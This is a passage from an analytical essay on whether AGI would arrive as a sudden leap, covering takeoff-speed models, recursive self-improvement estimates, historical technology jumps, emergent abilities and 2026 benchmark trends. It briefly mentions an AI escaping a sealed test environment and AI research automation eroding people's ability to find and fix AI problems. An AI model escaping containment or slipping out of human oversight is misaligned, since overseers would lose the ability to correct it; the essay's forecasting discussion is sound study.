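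World output is also an imperfect guide to what happens inside AI laboratories. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and points out that the AI part can grow for a long time before it affects the total. For example, suppose that AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and that its output grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World output then rises by 3%, 5%, 12% and 44% in the first four years, and by 145% in the fifth. It doubles within one year before it has ever doubled over four, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, although the AI sector has grown at the same rate throughout.

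*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes how quickly AI improves around the human level from how quickly its impact on the world increases. A related forecast, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. It gives about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years, if AGI comes by 2100. When takeoff is instead measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research, the chance falls to about 30%. The two figures differ only because they measure different periods of the same predicted future. The forecaster expects AI to automate AI research ahead of the wider economy, so by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it could already do well over 20% of the tasks in AI research.

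### What each kind of leap would mean for experience

People who ask whether AGI will be a leap may want to know whether progress will break from its trend, how fast progress will be, how soon AGI will come, whether AGI will affect the world abruptly, or whether building it will require a new method. These questions can have different answers, with different implications for anyone with experience of earlier AI.

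If general capability broke from its trend and jumped relative to inputs, people who had studied how models improve with scale would be wrong about the next model, perhaps badly. Other knowledge could remain useful. Deep Rybka 3, the program behind the chess jump of 2008, was a new version of the program that already led the Swedish list, and it still worked by searching through possible moves. Programmers who understood the old version had plenty of relevant experience with the new one. A player who had learned to exploit the old version's mistakes was probably worse off, because the new version made fewer of them. In AI, too, a jump would most reduce the value of experience that depends on what systems cannot yet do.

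If progress were fast but continuous, experience with one system would still help researchers with the next, but they would have less time to gain it. In the fifth year of the numerical example, inputs double every month, so a researcher would have weeks to study systems that earlier researchers could have studied for a year.

When AGI arrives is a separate question from how fast takeoff is. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* combines an early date with a gradual transition, and argues that a gradual transition is more likely if AGI comes soon. An early date also makes present experience more relevant, because developers will have had less time to abandon present methods. If AGI is many decades away, the experience of today's engineers will be much less relevant even if progress is smooth, because small differences between successive systems add up. Somebody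 who worked on the best chess program of 1984 knew a lot about the best program of 1985 but much less about the best program of 2023.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguish technical capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society. They cite a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Question wording may explain some of the gap, but the respondents evidently did not expect the second to follow automatically from the first. If society changed abruptly, employers and regulators might find their experience of little use, even if engineers had foreseen every technical step. Conversely, the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would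 give institutions years to learn from AI in use, even after a sudden technical advance.

A change of method can make experience obsolete without any jump in performance. Chess programs traditionally judged a position by rules written by people, such as how much each piece is worth. LC0 judges it with a large neural network that learned by playing against itself. Adrien (2024) found LC0 and Stockfish, a program from the older tradition, only four Elo points apart on the Swedish list. He overstates the contrast in methods, because Stockfish had by then adopted a small neural network of its own. But the year-end list for 2020, the first with that network, shows a gain of only 44 points, less than in an average year. Ratings may understate progress at this level because the best programs usually draw with one another, but they show no leap when programmers' skill at writing rules was losing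 its value.

Shah and colleagues recognise the same possibility in AI. They think it unlikely, but possible, that a new training method would cause a large jump while the general approach stayed the same. But a radical enough change of approach could bring an entirely new set of technical problems, and they say they would then have to fundamentally rethink their safety plan. Some experience would probably still be useful even then. Knowing how to write rules for a chess program is of little help in training a neural network, but the Swedish association could rate LC0 much as it had rated every program since 1984, by having it play the others.

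## Arguments that AGI would arrive as a leap, and the replies

People have argued for years about whether AI would make a sudden leap near the human level. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) complained that hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind, and she started a list of the arguments for a leap. She found none of them very compelling, but so many people who had thought about it disagreed that she suspected she was missing something. AI Impacts followed with a fuller list and concluded that none of the arguments gives much reason to expect a large jump, since such jumps are very rare in technology generally. It still considers the question open.

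The five most important arguments support different kinds of leap and differ in how much they would reduce the value of experience with current systems.

### Human evolution

One argument that AGI would arrive as a leap draws on human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees descend from an ancestor that lived perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet humans have built cities and gone to the moon.

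1. A small change in brains led to a vast change in what their owners could achieve.
2. AI researchers, like evolution, improve their systems in small steps.
3. So a small improvement in AI near the human level could also lead to a vast change in what it can achieve.

Some people attribute the gap in intelligence between apes and humans to brain size alone. If tripling an ape's brain produced that gap, developers might get a similar leap by running much the same software on more hardware.

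AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction, not for building cities or travelling to space, and by that standard it is unclear that humans were unusually far ahead of the apes before them. If evolution had favoured engineering all along, there would probably have been apes with chimpanzee-sized brains that were mediocre engineers. Christiano makes a similar reply in *Takeoff speeds*. AI developers do aim directly at useful abilities, so they should produce AI systems that are mediocre engineers before they produce good ones.

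Another problem with the hardware version is that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would buy it early and already be using enormous amounts by the time they neared the human level. That is roughly what has happened. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade.

Culture may also explain much of the gap between humans and apes. *Homo sapiens* is around 300,000 years old, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, and brains hardly changed in between. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at problems about space, quantity and cause, but they were far better at learning from others.

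This reply still allows for another kind of threshold, the point at which a group begins to invent skills faster than it forgets them. Past that point, even a slight surplus can build up over thousands of years. A modest change in brains could have carried humans across this threshold. Language models start out past it because developers train them on what people have already written down, but most current models learn little from their own work. If they could learn on the job and copy what they had learned to one another, they might begin to accumulate knowledge of their own, something like a second human culture.

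The claim that developers aim at useful abilities is also only partly true, because they aim at what they can measure. An ability that nobody measures or rewards could appear as a by-product, as mathematics did in humans.

If the argument from evolution were right, experience with current AI would help little with the questions that matter most. Someone who spent a lifetime studying the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees would have known a lot about how apes eat, fight and raise their young, but could hardly have foreseen nuclear weapons. The argument seems weak as it stands, mainly because its first premise compares brains with achievements that evolution was not selecting for.

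### One simple algorithm

Intelligence might be conceptually simple. People tend to discover simple things in a few steps, perhaps one, and if the thing is also very valuable, each step should bring a huge gain. So if there is a simple recipe for general intelligence, AI could go from limited to general soon after someone finds it.

AI Impacts gives some reasons people suspect such a recipe exists. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly, and the mental moves needed to play Go could conceivably be nearly all that a wide range of intellectual work requires. Some people think that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is already the recipe and only needs more hardware and some adjustment. But on that view the discovery has already been made, and the remaining progress would probably be gradual.

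But people have invented many simple and valuable things, and large jumps are still rare. Anyone who expects a jump for this reason has to show either that intelligence is far simpler than other inventions or that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

The history of AI gives the argument little support. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the fairly simple network design behind nearly all current language models. Its first score for translating English into German beat the previous best by a little over two points on a hundred-point scale. Its importance grew over several years as developers built larger versions. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and they attribute this largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs.

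By 1986 researchers knew the central method for training neural networks, but they lacked the computers and data to do much with it. Companies have since built vast data centres, so a new method would not face the same delay. If it used this hardware far better than present methods do, the gain could come quickly. This version of the argument seems the hardest to dismiss, though it still needs a reason to expect one large discovery instead of many small ones.

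A related argument is that developers can copy software at almost no cost, so the first AGI could soon become millions of AGIs. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer, but it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying would make a leap larger if AGI were already far better than the AI before it, but it would not cause the leap.

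If a new method replaced deep learning, much of what engineers know about building AI would no longer apply. They could probably keep more of what they know about testing it, as happened when computer chess changed methods.

### Thresholds

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking, suggested in 1959 that AI might have a critical size, beyond which machines could design better machines. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be "really useful until it is somewhere near to the critical size". If so, only a very short time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many extremely good ones.

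More generally, AI might become much more useful or powerful only once some underlying ability passes a threshold, so researchers could improve that ability for years with little to show for it before then.

Staying coherent over a long task may be such an ability. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that an AI system may have a roughly constant chance of failing in each unit of a task, however long the task is. If a single failed step ruins the task and each step has a chance *f* of failing, the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

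| Chance of failing at each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

For someone who only needs 1,000-step tasks done, the system goes from useless to fairly reliable as its failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.01%. But the task length in the last column grows tenfold each time the failure rate falls tenfold, with no sudden change. A system with a 1% failure rate almost never completes 1,000 steps, but it completes 50 steps more often than not, and someone will usually pay for those shorter tasks.

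So partial versions tend to be useful first, as they have been with AI. Contrary to Good's guess, people found language models useful well before any model could design its own successor.

AI Impacts adds an economic reason to expect smooth progress in things that people value. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets went faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so buyers would see no great leap in value for money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were a jump in explosive power for their weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

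Human level might be another threshold, because an AI slightly better than people would replace them and one slightly worse would not. The reply is that people vary widely in skill and machines overtake them task by task. People can also use a machine for the parts of a job it does well and do the rest themselves.

AI Impacts acknowledges that this last reply is weaker where speed matters, because a computer can't speed up the work that only people can do. If a computer does 90% of a job almost instantly and a person does the rest at the old pace, the job takes a tenth of the time. At 99% it takes a hundredth. Once the computer can do the last 1%, no person slows it down, so a small final improvement could speed up the whole job enormously.

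The economic reply also applies only to abilities that people pay for. Nobody pays an AI company for a model that can escape from a sealed test environment, so market forces give no reason to expect that ability to emerge gradually.

If AGI arrived by crossing a threshold, experience with current systems would still be useful to people who had studied the right underlying quantity, though it may be hard to know in advance which quantity that is. For example, engineers who knew only that a system always failed at 1,000-step tasks would be surprised when it began to succeed, but engineers who had measured its failure rate per step could have predicted the change.

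### A missing ingredient

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the idea that each improvement in AI is a step along a continuum that ends in human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum as the first of four fallacies about AI. Hubert Dreyfus and Mitchell both thought the obstacle AI researchers kept running into was common sense, the vast background knowledge that people use without noticing.

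LeCun makes a similar case against language models in particular. He argues that they learn mainly from text, which leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and handling things. They therefore lack a good internal model of the physical world, which they would need to predict the results of actions and plan ahead. He favours systems that would learn such a model from video and other sensory data.

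The common argument is that general intelligence needs some ingredient that current systems lack and that more of the same training will not supply. If this is true, AGI requires a new method.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from little data, which current AI lacks. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. After imitating human games, AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would accumulate about 23 years of play, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice. Its win rate then stopped rising. Some leading players guessed this was because they played it often enough to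 learn its weaknesses, while it could not learn theirs.

The comparison leaves out what people bring to the game, including evolved brains and years of experience with other things. But the gap is so large that accounting for these probably would not close it.

The same post claimed that language models, for all the text they had produced, had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field. Within a year this had become a poor argument. Genewein and colleagues list results from recent AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, faster methods of multiplying matrices, and proposals for using existing drugs against other diseases. Systems have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Some items on the list are only candidate results,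 and most are in mathematics or software, where a computer can check the answer.

This breadth is the best reply to Dreyfus and Mitchell. For decades, nearly every success in AI was narrow, like a chess program that offered no path to translating a novel. One general method of training now produces systems that can do law, chemistry, programming and much else. Dreyfus was mostly criticizing programs that followed explicit rules, and he argued that nobody could write down common sense as rules. Language models learn a good deal of common sense without being given such rules.

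The reply does not rule out that present methods lack something AGI needs. Current systems are still weak at learning from experience after training, and their success on problems with checkable answers may not extend to other kinds of problems. The critics seem to have been wrong that present methods could lead only to narrow systems, but they could still be right that these methods will fall short of AGI.

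The need for a new ingredient doesn't imply a sudden jump either. According to the forum post, there is no reason to think the missing knowledge would come suddenly and without warning. A first system with the right method might be worse than mature language models at most things, just as the first cars were less practical than horses. A jump seems more likely if developers could add the ingredient to models that were already superhuman in most other respects.

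Of the five arguments, this one bears most directly on whether AI engineers have relevant experience. If AGI needs an entirely different method, training language models may teach engineers little about how to build it or how it would go wrong. If the ingredient is something added to current models, such as a better way of storing memories, most of that experience would still apply.

### Recursive self-improvement

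AI already does part of the work of AI research, so better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In 1965 Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Each advance adds research effort but also leaves the next advance harder to find, so whether an explosion would happen depends on which effect is stronger.

The standard way to compare these effects comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it can do on a fixed amount of hardware, and let *I* be the amount of research effort. Then, with ^ meaning "to the power of",

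growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

Here *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps. *λ* is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

While people do the research, *I* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of hardware, *c*. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* = *c* × *A*. Putting this into the first equation gives

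growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *c*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

The ratio *λ*/*β* is known as the returns to research. If it exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, so progress keeps accelerating even with no new hardware and no human researchers. If it equals 1, growth is steady and exponential. If it is below 1, growth slows.

Researchers can estimate this ratio from past growth rates. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the increase in research effort just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so *λ* × (growth rate of *I*) = *β* × (growth rate of *A*). The returns to research then equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

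Chess software has the most readily available data. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated in 2024 that its returns to research were 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At 0.83, doubling research effort makes software about 1.8 times as efficient, which is not enough to double research effort again. But the threshold for acceleration is 1, only slightly more than one standard error away, so the data do not rule acceleration out.

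Estimates for AI itself tend to be higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They calculate that if AI research were fully automated, returns stayed at those levels and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

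The simple model leaves out the hardware that AI researchers need for experiments, and this or another bottleneck may well hold back an explosion. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they have to. Other possible bottlenecks include data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more.

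### Two attempts to measure the loop

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that in the simple model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of hardware can do on tasks AI has already taken over, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

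An explosion requires fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less computing power, but the tasks that people still have to do hold up overall progress. If only capability improves, the same hardware has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own returns ratio, and the lower of the two determines whether there is an explosion.

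The central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold, and 3.45 for capability. The efficiency estimate is a growth rate of 0.92 for efficiency divided by one of 0.86 for research effort. Tadepalli bases the capability estimate on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The tests measure the length of task that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still requires people, and attributes a little under half of the trend to better software and the rest to more hardware.

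All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the efficiency ratio fell short in 37%, only the capability ratio in 7%, and both in 7%.

The 49% figure depends on the chosen ranges and on several strong assumptions, and Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model counts the hardware needed to run AI researchers, but not the hardware they would need for experiments and training. It assumes that the relationships it models stay the same however advanced the software becomes. It also treats the length of a task as a good guide to whether AI can do it, and uses 96 tasks from METR's tests to represent the range of work in AI research, which makes the capability estimate look more secure than it probably is. The figure is also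 very sensitive to the speed of efficiency progress. The fifth of draws with the slowest progress produced no explosions, while 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth did.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They multiply three quantities, and the condition for acceleration is again that the product exceeds 1. The first is the returns to research, which they put at about 1. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient. They estimate this at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

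The second quantity must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. Over 16 points of progress since February 2025, staff at Anthropic went from reporting no clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive, which is equivalent to about 9% a point. People probably overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure may be lower.

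This suggests that AI progress is not yet driving its own acceleration, but the margin is small. Tadepalli reports an estimate of 1.89 for the returns to research in language models. At that value, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, so 9% would already exceed it. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

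*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) takes up the common observation that AI working on its own has so far found only the easy improvements in research. If so, its contribution could tail off once those are gone. An acceleration might also be confined to a few fields. AI could become very good at making its own training more efficient, which is easy to measure, without improving much at the work most people do. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they add that a narrow system might discover a much faster way to learn and so bring broad progress after all.

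### Why this is acceleration and not a jump

Even a successful feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity. Suppose *λ* − *β* is 0.2 and software efficiency takes 12 months to double for the first time. The equation then implies that each later doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. The second takes about 10.4 months, the third 9.1 months, the eleventh 3 months and the twenty-first about three weeks. Infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, which is impossible in practice, so some limit would have to stop the process first. But the software would pass through every level on the way, and no doubling would be much faster than the one before. AI Impacts points out that the result could still feel much like a jump to people living through it.

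The loop also would not have to start at any special level of intelligence. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a number much like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether a disease will spread. It compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder later research becomes. Above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 their effects fade. Unlike Good's critical size, this threshold depends on the whole research process, including how much of AI's contribution survives testing and human review.

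In Burtsev's model, the rate at which improvements compound rises smoothly from zero at the threshold, so compounding would at first be hard to tell from ordinary progress. The speed of progress would not prove whether AI research had crossed the threshold. The time needed to build and deploy each new model also limits how fast improvements can compound, however much research effort is available. A group of companies could cross the threshold together by learning from one another's advances, even if none could cross it alone.

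Recursive self-improvement therefore does not by itself make experience with current systems irrelevant, but people would have less and less time to learn from each new system, as with any fast but continuous progress. Chan and colleagues also warn that as AI takes over the research, people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix its problems. Engineers might then start with plenty of relevant experience but stop gaining more just as the systems began to change fastest.

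## Whether AI progress has jumped so far

None of the arguments for a leap shows how likely one is. A leap to AGI would be less surprising if other technologies had often made sudden jumps, or if AI had already made one.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts collected candidates for past jumps, such as the printing press and the cotton gin, from its own researchers, online searches and members of the public, to whom it offered a bounty. For each candidate, the researchers found a measure with historical data and calculated the size of any jump at every new data point. They examined 38 measures in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings and deaths from syphilis.

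*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead of its trend. In 48 of them, the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to be very remarkable. Another five were clear jumps of 10 to 100 years, and ten were clear jumps of more than a century. The ten are the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German long-range gun of the First World War), the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor from 1987.

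About a third of the measures contain at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The researchers call this a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because they chose measures that were likely to contain them. They may have missed a few jumps by following some measures for fairly short periods, but their choice of measures probably affects the figure much more.

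Other researchers have doubted that technologies jump at all. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) concludes that no known results show statistically reliable jumps in performance. The later AI Impacts list doesn't quite answer this, because its researchers used their own judgment to decide whether each jump was a clear break from the trend. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) cites 2005 work by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, who found that 14 technologies improved in steps, with limited improvement in between. But some of these steps may only have made up for the slow period before them, and the formula would not count those as jumps.

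Of 16 measures that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, 11 jumped by more than a century's worth of progress at least once, counting unclear cases. None of the six measures closer to what a product is for, such as how much cotton one person could gin in a day, jumped that far. The Great Eastern, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but ran at a loss for years. The samples are small, but they fit the argument that progress is smoother in things people pay for.

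The Atlantic flight of 1919 shows how gradual progress can cause a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete for the Atlantic crossing record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The jump to intercontinental missiles had a similar cause. An unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any aircraft of the time. Grace thinks people watching the trends could plausibly have predicted this jump.

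This history is hard to turn into odds for AI. On average, each measure had one clear jump of more than a century of progress per thousand years. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, and AI sets records far more often than shipbuilders did. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, 13 models in turn took the top score on its Capabilities Index between September 2024 and June 2026. The chance that at least one of them would be a jump of this size is about 0.2% if we apply the base rate per year and about 17% if we apply it per record. The second figure seems far too high, since a century of progress at AI's current pace would be an extraordinary amount. Still, the two figures are so far apart that we can conclude little more from the base rate than that very large jumps are unusual.

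AI Impacts studied two areas of AI, computer chess and image recognition, among others, and found no jump of ten years in either. In image recognition, a neural network called AlexNet won the main annual competition in 2012, which led much of the field to take up deep learning. The best error rate had been about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to about 16%. That is a jump of around three years, though the earlier trend is very weak because it rests on only two data points.

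### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The first large dispute about jumps in language models concerned individual skills. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models could barely add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), when their scores rose sharply.

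Rylan Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues replied in the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused most of these leaps. A model that got one digit of a sum wrong received no credit. When the researchers instead scored answers by how close they were to the right one, the GPT-3 models improved steadily with size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough rule.

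A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes a ten-step task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 75% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 85% | 19.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

Per-step reliability rises by five points with each row. The first increase raises the chance of completing the task by about 3 points, and the last raises it by 25. A small test makes the change look even sharper. If researchers set 20 of these tasks, a model that is 70% reliable per step has a 56% chance of failing all of them, so it may well appear to lack the ability altogether.

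Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind caution that the harsh measure may still be the one that matters. Lawyers, for instance, can't file a document that meets only nine of its ten requirements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes a test of legal work that a model passes only if it meets every requirement. OpenAI reports that its new model more than doubled the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A lawyer would rightly see a big difference between the two models, even if OpenAI's is only slightly more reliable on each requirement.

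The two sides are therefore compatible, since both describe a threshold effect. Schaeffer's reply helps forecasters only if someone can find the smoothly changing quantity in time.

### Forecasting new abilities

Developers can forecast a language model's average error in predicting text very well. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that this error falls along a smooth curve as the model's size, its training data and the computation used to train it grow. Forecasting a particular skill from that curve is much harder. Schaeffer and colleagues later traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests, where a forecaster has to predict how much probability a larger model will give to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined published data and found that performance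 on individual tasks scaled predictably only 39% of the time.

Averages over many tests are steadier than single scores, because a surprise on one test moves the average only a little. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record scores on its index since September 2024 and found a rise of 14 points a year. The line predicts that a new record on 3 September 2026 would be 165.3, with a 90% chance that it falls between 162 and 171. Even this range covers more than seven months of progress, so a moderately surprising score could still fall within it.

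Epoch AI used data from 1 September 2026. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### GPT-6 Astra and the trend

Astra scored 167 on the index, well inside the expected range. OpenAI's previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7 when it came out on 23 April. A trend of 14 points a year predicts a gain of 5.1 points over the 19 weeks between the two releases, and the actual gain was 5.3. The formula converts that 0.2-point difference into a jump of about five days.

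That comparison is slightly unfair to Astra's rivals, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the record in June with a score of 162.5. Astra was about a month ahead of the trend measured from that score, and about six weeks ahead measured from Epoch AI's fitted line. Astra's score is rounded, which alone could shift these results by about two weeks in either direction.

On a different index, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that Astra only tied with Claude Fable 5.1, though at about 40% of Fable's cost per task.

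Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that Brockman had emphasised, seem to show a different pattern. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in late March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

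From March to July, the best score rose by about 7.4 percentage points a month. At that rate it would have been about 40% when Astra came out. Astra beat this by about 22 points, or three months of progress.

The jump disappears under a trend with a different shape. Scores on a test like this can't rise in a straight line for long, because they start near zero and stop at 100%. Statisticians often convert such scores to the logarithm of the odds, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), where *s* is the score as a fraction. If this quantity had risen at a steady rate since March, Astra would have scored about 66%, slightly more than it did.

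| Measure | Assumed trend | Expected score | Astra's score | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year from GPT-5.5 Pro | 166.8 | 167 | 5 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5 | 165.8 | 167 | 1 month |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Fitted line | 165.3 | 167 | 6 weeks |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Straight line | 40% | 62.7% | 3 months |
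| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Straight line in log-odds | 66% | 62.7% | None |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | Straight line | 40% | 99.9% | 8 months |

The last row of the table isn't a like-for-like comparison. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees and what it can store during a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's neutral Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which Live Science describes as proprietary software that rival developers can't use. That 37-point increase is larger than the 33-point gap between Astra and Opus 5. Somebody using Astra with that software would benefit from the extra points, but we can't infer much about the model itself from them, because nobody knows how Opus 5 would have done with equally well-suited software.

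The three scores also can't establish a trend. They provide only two intervals, one to set the rate of progress and one to compare with it, so choosing a different starting point can produce almost any answer. For example, if GPT-4 would have scored zero in March 2023, the best score took three years to reach 0.50%, and at that rate Opus 5 was a jump of nearly 180 years. AI Impacts would not count this as a clear jump, and rightly so, because the test registered almost no progress until models were good enough to score on it.

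None of the more sensible calculations gives a leap close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires. But ten years may be too high a standard for AI. A ten-year leap would be 140 points on Epoch AI's index, while the entire distance from LLaMA-7B, a small language model that Meta released in February 2023, to Astra is only 71. Even a one-year leap, which is 14 points, would surprise almost everybody in the industry, and Astra's leap was smaller than that.

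Newer models may be somewhat further ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists 173 as the best score so far on the index. The trend line is at 168 for mid-November 2026, so the leader would be about four months ahead, close to the top of the expected range. Some of this lead may come from Epoch AI re-estimating old scores as new results arrive. The same page gives GPT-5.2, an older model, a score of 155, up from 153.3 in the September data. If the leader's score includes a similar increase, the lead shrinks to about three months.

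OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it announced in November, look like ordinary progress. The new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work and by 9 points on a test of scientific work. OpenAI says the new model did both at less than a third of the cost, so the gain in performance per dollar would be considerably larger.

### The faster trend since 2024

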